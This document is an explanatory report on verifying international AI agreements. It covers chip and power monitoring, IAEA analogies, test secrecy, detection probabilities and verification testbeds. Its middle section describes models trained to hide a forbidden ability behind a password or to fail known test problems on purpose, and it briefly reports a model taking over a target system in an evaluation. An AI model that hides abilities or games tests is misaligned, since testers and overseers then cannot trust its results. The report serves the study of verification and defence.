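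*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) collects ten early proposals for detecting unauthorised AI training and data centres. States could use five of them without the suspected state's permission: satellite and heat imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three are inspections, which require access to data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two require chips that report their location or any unauthorised use.

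Wasil and colleagues also describe how a state might evade the methods that need no permission. It could build a data centre underground and pump the heat into a lake, put one inside a power plant, buy equipment through shell companies, or use older chips. Many more proposals have appeared since. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed plans for international agreements, one of which lists about a hundred measures.

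Baker and colleagues try to combine such measures into six layers. Each layer would cover all four tasks, so if one failed, the others would still cover them.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | The chips record what they run, for confidential checking | A state may not trust the chip's maker, and existing chips may be insecure |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
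| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, while secured computers check the declared work | The methods have unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations through protected channels | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Each state collects its own information | Other states can't easily check it |

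The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect states to find ways around the technical layers until researchers solve a list of remaining problems. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more doubtful about whistleblowers, because a state can choose loyal staff, threaten their families, or keep a violation away from anyone in the whistleblower programme. They expect such programmes to be useful in open academic research but not in militaries or secret government projects. That seems right, and a state would be most likely to keep a forbidden model in a secret government project.

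This monitoring is better suited to verifying limits on computing than rules about behaviour. Training a frontier model from scratch takes thousands of chips for months, the scale that Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to detect. Far fewer chips may be enough to run a single copy of a model, or to give an existing model a forbidden ability through extra training. Of the six layers, only the chip features and network taps might detect such small amounts of computing. A state could in time show convincingly that it wasn't running an undeclared frontier model for millions of users, but it would be much harder to show that no intelligence unit had a copy.

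### The right model and its real behaviour

Scher and Thiergart write that when one state tests another's model, the test must examine the right model, protect both sides' secrets and measure what it is supposed to measure. In 2024 they thought researchers had nearly worked out how to meet the first two requirements in theory, at least for simple tests. They estimated that a protected computer that could confirm that the same model was trained, tested and deployed would take one to four years to develop. Until then, inspectors could watch the tested state's staff run the tests, although they might see too much or too little.

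They were less hopeful about measurement, writing that it may be impossible to prove that testers had brought out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they did this work, has since published an informal overview of it. MIRI's *Summary* says that as of 2026 AI models' abilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

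A model may behave differently because it recognises the test, but when states verify each other's compliance, the prover may also have trained the model to deceive the testers. Harack and colleagues describe a model that shows a forbidden ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the password is six random words from a list of 7,776, there are about 2 × 10²³ possibilities, which is too many to guess. Extra training may not reveal the ability either, because a well-locked ability may leave no trace for the training to strengthen.

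Testers can look for such a lock by using the prover's training method to build several small models on data that the verifier knows. They can then measure how the score rises with model size and predict the full model's score. If they predict 30% and the model scores 12%, they have reason to investigate. Harack and colleagues would also examine the training plan and require proof that the prover followed it. But this may mean examining the training code, which could be the prover's most valuable secret.

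Testing each model thoroughly can still miss what several models can do together. A state might divide a task among linked models that each pass when tested alone. Harack and colleagues don't have a firm answer to this problem.

They also suggest capping model size a little below the smallest model that anyone thinks could be a serious threat. The behaviour rule would then depend partly on a computing limit. This may be the most realistic arrangement, because the cap limits how dangerous a hidden ability could be, and the tests check models below it for problems. The cap would need regular revision as algorithms improved.

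### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked states' declarations for decades. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined whether each of 24 IAEA tools could have a counterpart in AI. Krawec considered the technical difficulty, the institutions needed, the political will and the time required, and discussed three tools in detail.

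| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, updated twice a day and checked by analysts | A public database of model releases, research, patents and hardware shipments | High, because anyone could build it |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state must declare | Extra disclosures by developers about incidents, audits and tests | Medium, because developers must be willing |
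| Complete list of the nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low, because no international body can demand it |

These ratings measure how easy each tool is to introduce. The order might well be reversed if the tools were rated on how likely they are to reveal a violation. A secret model might not appear in any news report or voluntary disclosure, but a hardware list could reveal that chips were missing.

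Nuclear inspectors use such lists to calculate a material balance. The same calculation works for chips. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends away 500, it should have 11,500 at the end. If the inspectors count 11,300, the operator has to explain what happened to the other 200.

The calculation doesn't work for models. Stealing uranium leaves less of it in the store, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors could find every declared model where it should be while a copy ran in another country. A model can also change quickly after a test. Turning civilian uranium into weapons material takes a large industrial plant, but a modest amount of extra training might remove a model's safeguards or teach it a new skill within days. A hash would reveal the change only in copies that the verifier knows about and can check.

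The IAEA's practice of cross-checking transfers better to AI. The agency compares what a state declares with what its own inspectors find and with information from other sources, so a cheating state has to keep all three consistent. Harack and colleagues point out that declarations also help the verifier, who then only has to find one discrepancy. If a state declares 10,000 chips at a site that uses enough electricity for 20,000, the verifier can ask for an explanation without knowing what any undeclared chips are being used for.

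*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA can work only with a state's consent and can't enforce compliance by itself. The paper also describes a looser model, the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. A similar group for AI could agree on tests to run before a system's release and check whether each government applied them to its own companies.

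### What tests and monitoring give away

Even when a test result is authentic, each side has to consider what information it gives away. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that better verification can make an agreement harder to accept. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that the access a state needs to judge another state's compliance can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war.

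Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose and is visible to satellites, a data centre may serve a chatbot, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency at the same time. Records of how busy its chips are could reveal how often the laboratory trains new models and where its bottlenecks lie. The monitoring state could combine these records with satellite images, hiring patterns and electricity use, or keep them for a future AI system to analyse. Daley therefore wants the monitored state to be able to check what the monitoring state collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is still conjecture whether anyone can do this against a hostile state.

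Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, answers this kind of worry by arguing that software has an advantage over human inspectors. An inspector remembers what they see, but both sides can examine a program in advance to make sure it releases only the agreed result. Harack concedes that today's protected chips may not withstand an attack by a great power, and proposes running the most sensitive checks in a jointly overseen data centre.

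This is a good answer for a single test, but it only partly answers Daley, who is also concerned about what a long series of permitted results reveals.

The verifier could also use a test to spy. Harack and colleagues describe a secret test of whether a model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, which could reveal a weakness in the prover's military. To prevent this, experts from neutral states could inspect the test, or the prover could have the right to refuse it. Refusing a reasonable test would look suspicious, so a prover with nothing to hide would have reason to use this right sparingly.

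The opposite danger is that the prover learns something from the test. A question about biological weapons may contain knowledge that the prover lacks. The prover could use a set of graded problems to train the ability they were meant to detect. If testers explain how they got the best performance out of a model, a rival can use the same methods.

Knowing the test also helps a state hide an ability. If the prover had all 1,000 hacking problems, it could train a model to fail most of them while remaining able to solve similar ones. The model might then score 12% on the known problems and 40% on new ones. The verifier can guard against this by revealing only 500 problems and keeping the rest secret. If the model hasn't been trained to fail the known problems, its scores on the two sets should normally be within about four percentage points of each other, so a 28-point gap would be strong evidence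 of cheating.

Harack and colleagues recommend developing the testing infrastructure in public, so that anyone can look for flaws, and keeping at least some of the test content secret. They want each major state to have private tests that it never shows to anybody. The American bill that would bar entities under Chinese influence from CAISI's resources could serve a similar purpose.

It seems sensible to share the threshold, the scoring rules and some harmless sample problems, and to withhold dangerous questions and the methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. The prover would then have to accept the result of a test it couldn't fully read. That may be unavoidable when the test concerns biological weapons, but for many other abilities the states could write the problems together and draw a new random selection for each test.

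### Catching a violation in time

Wasil and colleagues say that verification should give "early and reliable" warning, before a state gains a meaningful advantage from its violation. Testing a model before release allows some time for this warning, as long as the state waits for the result. A ban on possessing an ability allows no such time, because the state breaks it as soon as a model with that ability exists.

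Suppose the verifier tests a state's models every six months, and each test has an independent 60% chance of exposing a violation. A violation that starts at a random moment will last about seven months on average before a test exposes it. AI models can become much more capable in that time. GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take over Zero Energy, but the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run.

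The verifier must also be able to respond to inconclusive evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could ask for clarification first, then investigate, demand more intrusive checks, ask for a temporary pause and finally impose partial penalties. States would save time in a crisis by agreeing on these steps in advance.

### How the uncertainties combine

To catch a hidden breach of the hacking rule, the verifier might have to learn that the model exists, obtain the true version, bring out its ability and get an authentic result. If these four steps are independent and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is

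0.9⁴ = 0.656, or about 66%.

A third of such violations would escape, although every step looks fairly dependable.

Using two independent methods at each step, both 90% effective, raises the chance of success to 99% at each step and to about 96% across all four steps. Harack and colleagues recommend parallel checks for this reason.

The two checks must be independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance at each step that one weakness defeats both, perhaps because they use chips from the same maker. Each step then succeeds only about 94% of the time, and the chance of catching the violation falls from 96% to 78%.

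These figures cover one way of cheating, but a state can choose among several. If the verifier would catch a falsified test 95% of the time and a hidden data centre only half the time, a rational state that wants to cheat will build the data centre. Improving the test further would then achieve almost nothing. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by whichever of the four tasks it does worst.

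More checks also produce more false alarms. If a verifier runs eight independent checks and each wrongly flags an honest state 2% of the time, there is a 15% chance that at least one will. This is another reason to respond to a first warning with questions rather than penalties.

The level of certainty needed depends on how much a state can gain by cheating. With a 66% chance of detection, cheating isn't worthwhile if the penalty is a little more than half as large as the gain. With a 20% chance, the penalty must be more than four times the gain. But if an AI system could give one country a lasting military advantage, penalties of any size might fail to deter cheating, because the winner could ignore them. Daley makes the related point that a state expecting such an advantage has little reason to accept monitoring.

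How much evidence of compliance is enough is ultimately a political decision for governments. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. States negotiating over AI might likewise have to leave out whatever they can't check.

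### Can it be done?

Harack and colleagues (July 2025) give the most detailed optimistic answer. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, militaries use AI for secret work, and agreements cover even that work. They still conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology.

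| Agreement | Could states verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate the computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

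The agreements that states could already verify mostly concern sharing. Rules that depend on testing models fall under data centre regulation, which would first need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. "Many agreements" is therefore a fair summary of what states could already verify, but quoting it to support relying on test results today would be misleading.

*A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, as saying of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He contrasts this with the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, when verification was possible.

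Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, answers that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, not trust. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that states can limit the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Wagman's answer addresses the first half of Sacks's statement but makes the second half more important, because states that don't trust each other need better verification than states that do.

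Researchers from the US and China are working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that can be checked through oversight, proofs or monitoring infrastructure. It cautions that some of these methods are much more developed than others, and that both governments would still have to accept them.

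Sacks is right about a ban on possessing models with a certain ability, since nobody can yet show that a state has no such model anywhere. But his statement is too sweeping, because some narrower promises can be checked. Inspectors could already count the chips in declared data centres, and a foreign government can repeat many tests on a publicly available model. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company might recognise the testers' accounts and give them a safer model. The testers could reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts and comparing the answers with those that other customers receive.

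Daley considers an agreement under which each state would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and allow some monitoring, but both could go on building more capable models. This would reduce the chance of surprise, and each state would know which of the other's new models to ask about before they entered service.

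## Testbeds for trying out the verification methods themselves

The earlier estimate that a verifier would catch about two-thirds of hidden breaches assumed that each detection step works 90% of the time. To learn the real rate for an inspection method, someone has to try it against people who are doing their best to cheat. A testbed can be used to test the method this way. One team plays a state that sometimes breaks a rule and hides it, a second team plays the inspectors, and referees who know the truth score the inspectors' verdicts.

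Such a trial should measure four things:

- missed violations, the share of real breaches that the inspectors fail to report
- false alarms, the share of honest cases that they report as breaches
- secrets leaked, meaning whatever the inspectors learn beyond what the agreement entitles them to know
- the cost to the host in equipment, staff time and lost work

The first two figures mean little apart. Inspectors who accuse everybody miss nothing, and inspectors who accuse nobody raise no false alarms.

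### Real and fake warheads in 1967

In 1967 the United States tested whether inspectors could tell that nuclear weapons presented for destruction were real. It had proposed that both superpowers destroy nuclear weapons and transfer the uranium to peaceful uses. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes how teams of American officers inspected 40 real weapons and 32 fakes at four levels of access.

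| What inspectors could use at each level, in addition to the levels above | Fakes they caught | Real weapons they called fake | Classified facts exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A view of the outside, with weights and dimensions | 3% | 15% | 34 |
| A look through access doors, and Geiger counters | 40% | 10% | 41 |
| Instruments that identify radioactive materials | 53% | 8% | 60 |
| X-ray images | 62% | 5% | 112 |

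At the lowest level of access, a team inspecting all 72 weapons would have called about seven of them fake, and six of those would have been real, so an accusation was evidence that the weapon was genuine. At the highest level, about 20 of 22 accusations would have been right, but the team would still have missed 12 fakes. These rates depend on the quality of the fakes, which the organisers had designed to pass at particular levels of access.

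Inspections that detected more also exposed more secrets. Nobody had tried to hide the classified features, and the agency thought a purpose-built plant could protect most of them. But the plant would have had to restrict inspectors to a superficial look, from which they had learned almost nothing.

Inspectors did worse at the laboratory checks, where they caught seven of the 187 measurements of uranium and plutonium samples that the hosts falsified. The agency called this 4% rate a substantial risk for a cheat, which is reasonable if the cheat must falsify many samples. If each of 20 falsified samples had an independent 4% chance of detection, inspectors would catch at least one 56% of the time. However, most of the seven detections came from faulty equipment or mistakes by laboratory staff. The hosts also got better with practice, and the last team of inspectors, who were professional scientists,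 caught nothing.

The agency concluded that inspectors needed complete control of the laboratory. It also wanted another trial, using the actual weapons and buildings, before any foreign inspector arrived. The 1967 trial took about 43 person-years of work.

### The seismic network before the test ban

Seismologists ran a longer series of trials. In 1976, the Geneva conference that later negotiated the nuclear test ban set up a group of experts to work out how countries could jointly detect underground explosions. The group's second large trial ran for 42 days in 1991, with 60 stations in 34 countries. The participants had agreed beforehand on what information to collect for the evaluation, according to the Conference on Disarmament.

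Four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, analysed the measurements. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reports that only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins came from all four centres. About a fifth of the detections reached the centres late, and the bulletins usually appeared a day or two behind their seven-day schedule. About half of the participating stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up small quarry blasts there but had sparse coverage of Africa and South America.

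Researchers compared the network's bulletins with those of local observatories to find out what it missed. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research centre, reports that in western and northern Norway the network detected 90% of events at about magnitude 2.5. The events were earthquakes and quarry blasts, so the measurement didn't require a bomb test. But nobody was trying to conceal them, so the trial measured the network's sensitivity and not its resistance to cheating. The group also had not yet studied how to tell an explosion from an earthquake.

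The third trial began full operation in January 1995, with one data centre instead of four. Experts who understood the system but did not run it evaluated the trial, a practice that NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) recommends. After a year, 45 countries were supplying data, but coverage was still uneven, some communication links were inadequate, and in some places the network could not yet locate events as precisely as planned. Even so, most of the main seismic stations proposed for the treaty were already taking part while diplomats were still negotiating it. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and the experts had advised keeping the trial going until the treaty's own organisation took over (Conference on Disarmament).

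### A mock warhead in Norway

Britain and Norway tested people and procedures more than instruments. In exercises in 2008 and 2009, Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played the inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. Swapping roles reduced the risk that Norwegians would learn real weapon secrets. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

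Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an information barrier, a device the two countries built together. It measured the radiation from a closed container, showed only a green or red light, and then deleted the measurements. The device worked all four times the inspectors used it. But some seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. The hosts also had too few escorts, which gave some inspectors the chance to take measurements unsupervised.

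Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations. The inspectors were confident that the declared object had gone through the whole process, but nothing they used could prove that it had been the declared weapon. Nobody in the exercise tried to cheat, so there is no way to tell whether the inspectors' confidence was justified. Norway and the United Kingdom recognised part of this problem and called for a way to measure confidence. They also planned to have the device check the grade and mass of the plutonium, and they held another exercise in 2010 (UK-Norway Initiative (2012)).

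Participants can also have too little confidence in a verification process. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain held an exercise in which they played two nuclear-armed states checking each other. Hauck and Russell (2016) reviewed it in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes from the exercise that participants' shared confidence in the process was easy to disrupt, even between close allies.

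### Lucid's testbed in Europe

The closest AI counterpart to the 1967 trial is a testbed that the start-up Lucid Computing says it is building and operating at a government-funded research institute. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes four parts: a working cluster, hardware that produces evidence about the cluster, an independent red team, and publication rules that the parties agree on before testing starts.

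The first version adds monitoring equipment to two servers with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each. It will test claims about where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. A separate processor starts before the rest of the server, checks its firmware and signs readings of its power use. Network equipment measures and limits the traffic. The main chips produce attestations of the software and model. Another computer in the cluster then compares this evidence with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt, without keeping the traffic.

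Lucid develops this technology and has an interest in showing that it works, so the institute controls the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. Lucid has also promised to publish failures. These are good rules, and separating builders from evaluators worked for the seismologists. But Lucid's announcement doesn't name the institute, so outsiders can't yet judge its skill or independence.

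The project is due to last 18 months. Its targets include estimating the amount of computation from power use to within 10%, detecting when somebody moves the chips without permission, detecting network traffic above an approved limit, and fixing every serious software flaw the testers find. None of these targets sets a maximum rate of false alarms or missed violations. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, a 10% error would equal the work of 1,000 chips, so power readings would need support from other evidence.

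Lucid itself says that the system is not ready for a treaty, that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that it can't check undeclared computers. The announcement contains no results.

### Network taps and a sealed cluster

Another group of researchers wants a system that works even if neither state trusts the other's chips. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, where about 40 people mostly agreed on what to build first. A later working draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, sets out the design.

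Network taps in the prover's data centre record the traffic to and from its AI servers. The prover keeps the recordings and sends the verifier only their hashes. The verifier later picks a random sample of the recordings, and an isolated cluster on the prover's site re-runs the corresponding work and releases a verdict in an agreed format. Each state supplies its own processors for the security checks, and the two sets check each other. The only components both states have to trust are simple optical parts that they can take apart and inspect.

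The draft puts unusual weight on false alarms. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray, and an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as cheating. The system would screen millions of workloads a day, so even with one false alarm per million checks, the verifier would have to investigate several every day.

False alarms are easy to measure because ordinary honest work supplies the test cases. Three million checks without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, and the system could run that many in a day or so. Missed violations are much harder to measure because skilled people have to invent each new attempt at cheating.

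The full design exists only on paper, and its draft is still open for criticism before anyone tests the design by attacking it in a laboratory. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that Amodo, a British engineering firm, is building a pilot of part of the idea. The pilot uses one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips and combines network taps with DiFR, which compares an original run's tokens with those of a re-run.

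### Proposals for government programmes

*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, published by Tom Milton in August 2026, proposes that Britain fund this work. Milton runs Amodo and acknowledges the conflict of interest. Under his proposal, AISI would begin by reviewing existing pilots and perhaps attacking them, to see whether it could disguise training as ordinary use. It would then set up its own verification team, give grants and host joint experiments with companies and other governments. International experiments would follow in 2027. The experiments could use data centres in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has designated for building them.

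Milton estimates that the world has about 15 full-time engineers on this problem and has spent less than £15 million on it, so a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. These estimates are rough and come from someone seeking support, but they suggest that the effort is small. Fifteen engineers would need almost three years to do as much work as went into the 1967 trial. Interest extends beyond these engineers, since more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on related methods in May (*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026)).

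AISI and Britain's cyber security agency have the right skills, but Britain trains no frontier models, so a realistic trial would need help from American developers. China might also doubt results from a close American ally. Chinese experts would eventually have to attack the method too before it could count as evidence between China and the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

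Other recommendations are broader. IFP, an American think tank, wants countries with national AI institutes to build verification capacity together. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests a verification project inside any future US government programme to build advanced AI.

| Project | Stage | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid's testbed | Under way on two servers | The host institute has government funding; Lucid doesn't say who pays for the testbed |
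| Amodo's pilot | Under construction on one rack | Amodo names no funder |
| Complete system of taps and sealed cluster | Working draft | None stated |
| British verification team and joint experiments | Proposal | Milton suggests £10 million |
| Joint work by national AI institutes | Recommendation | None stated |

### Scoring a promise not to train

One of Amodo's example claims is that a cluster only runs models and doesn't train them. Suppose an agreement requires this, and researchers use a testbed with 16 chips to try out a method for checking it. A cheat aims to do 1,000 chip-hours of secret training, enough in this invented case to teach an existing model a forbidden skill. The 16 chips provide 384 chip-hours a day.

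The trial lasts 160 days. On 100 of them, the cluster runs only legitimate work, and these days include busy periods, software updates and equipment failures. On the other 60, the red team also secretly trains a model, using one of three shares of the cluster. The inspectors don't know which days include secret training.

| Share of the cluster used for secret training | Time needed for 1,000 chip-hours | Days on which inspectors caught it |
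|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52 days | 8 of 20 |
| 20% | 13 days | 17 of 20 |
| 50% | 5 days | 20 of 20 |

At the 5% share, the inspectors miss 60% of the violations, but the cheat has to escape detection for 52 days in a row. If each day gives the inspectors an independent 40% chance, they are practically certain to catch the cheat before the training is finished. If whatever hides the training on the first day also hides it on every later day, the cheat's chance of success stays at 60%. One-day sessions can't show which case is closer to the truth, so the trial should also include several complete attempts. At the 50% share, the inspectors catch all 20 violations, but this shows only that the detection rate is probably above 86%, and only for the kinds of concealment that the red team tried.

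If the inspectors also raise an alarm on three of the 100 honest days, an honest state would face about 11 false accusations a year for this one cluster. A second check that cleared 95% of them would leave about one every two years, but it would probably require the state to reveal more information. The trial should therefore include the second check and measure how much information it reveals.

To measure leaks, the host could first list 50 facts it wants to keep secret, such as the size of its model or its number of customers. A separate team would then receive everything the inspectors saw and try to work out these facts. If it worked out four, the score would be four out of 50, though this count ignores that some secrets matter more than others. After the 1967 trial, experts rated the additional information from X-ray images at 97 on average, compared with about 9 for what the outside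 of a weapon revealed.

Monitoring equipment that costs 4% as much as the cluster is within the network-tap draft's limit of 10% but above its ideal of 1%. The host should also count the cost of staff time and any slowdown in its ordinary work.

Whether the method passes depends on how the two states weigh these results. A state that fears being cheated will care most about the 60% miss rate, while one that expects frequent inspections will care more about the 11 false accusations. The two states should agree on the pass marks before the trial, when neither knows which of them the results will favour.
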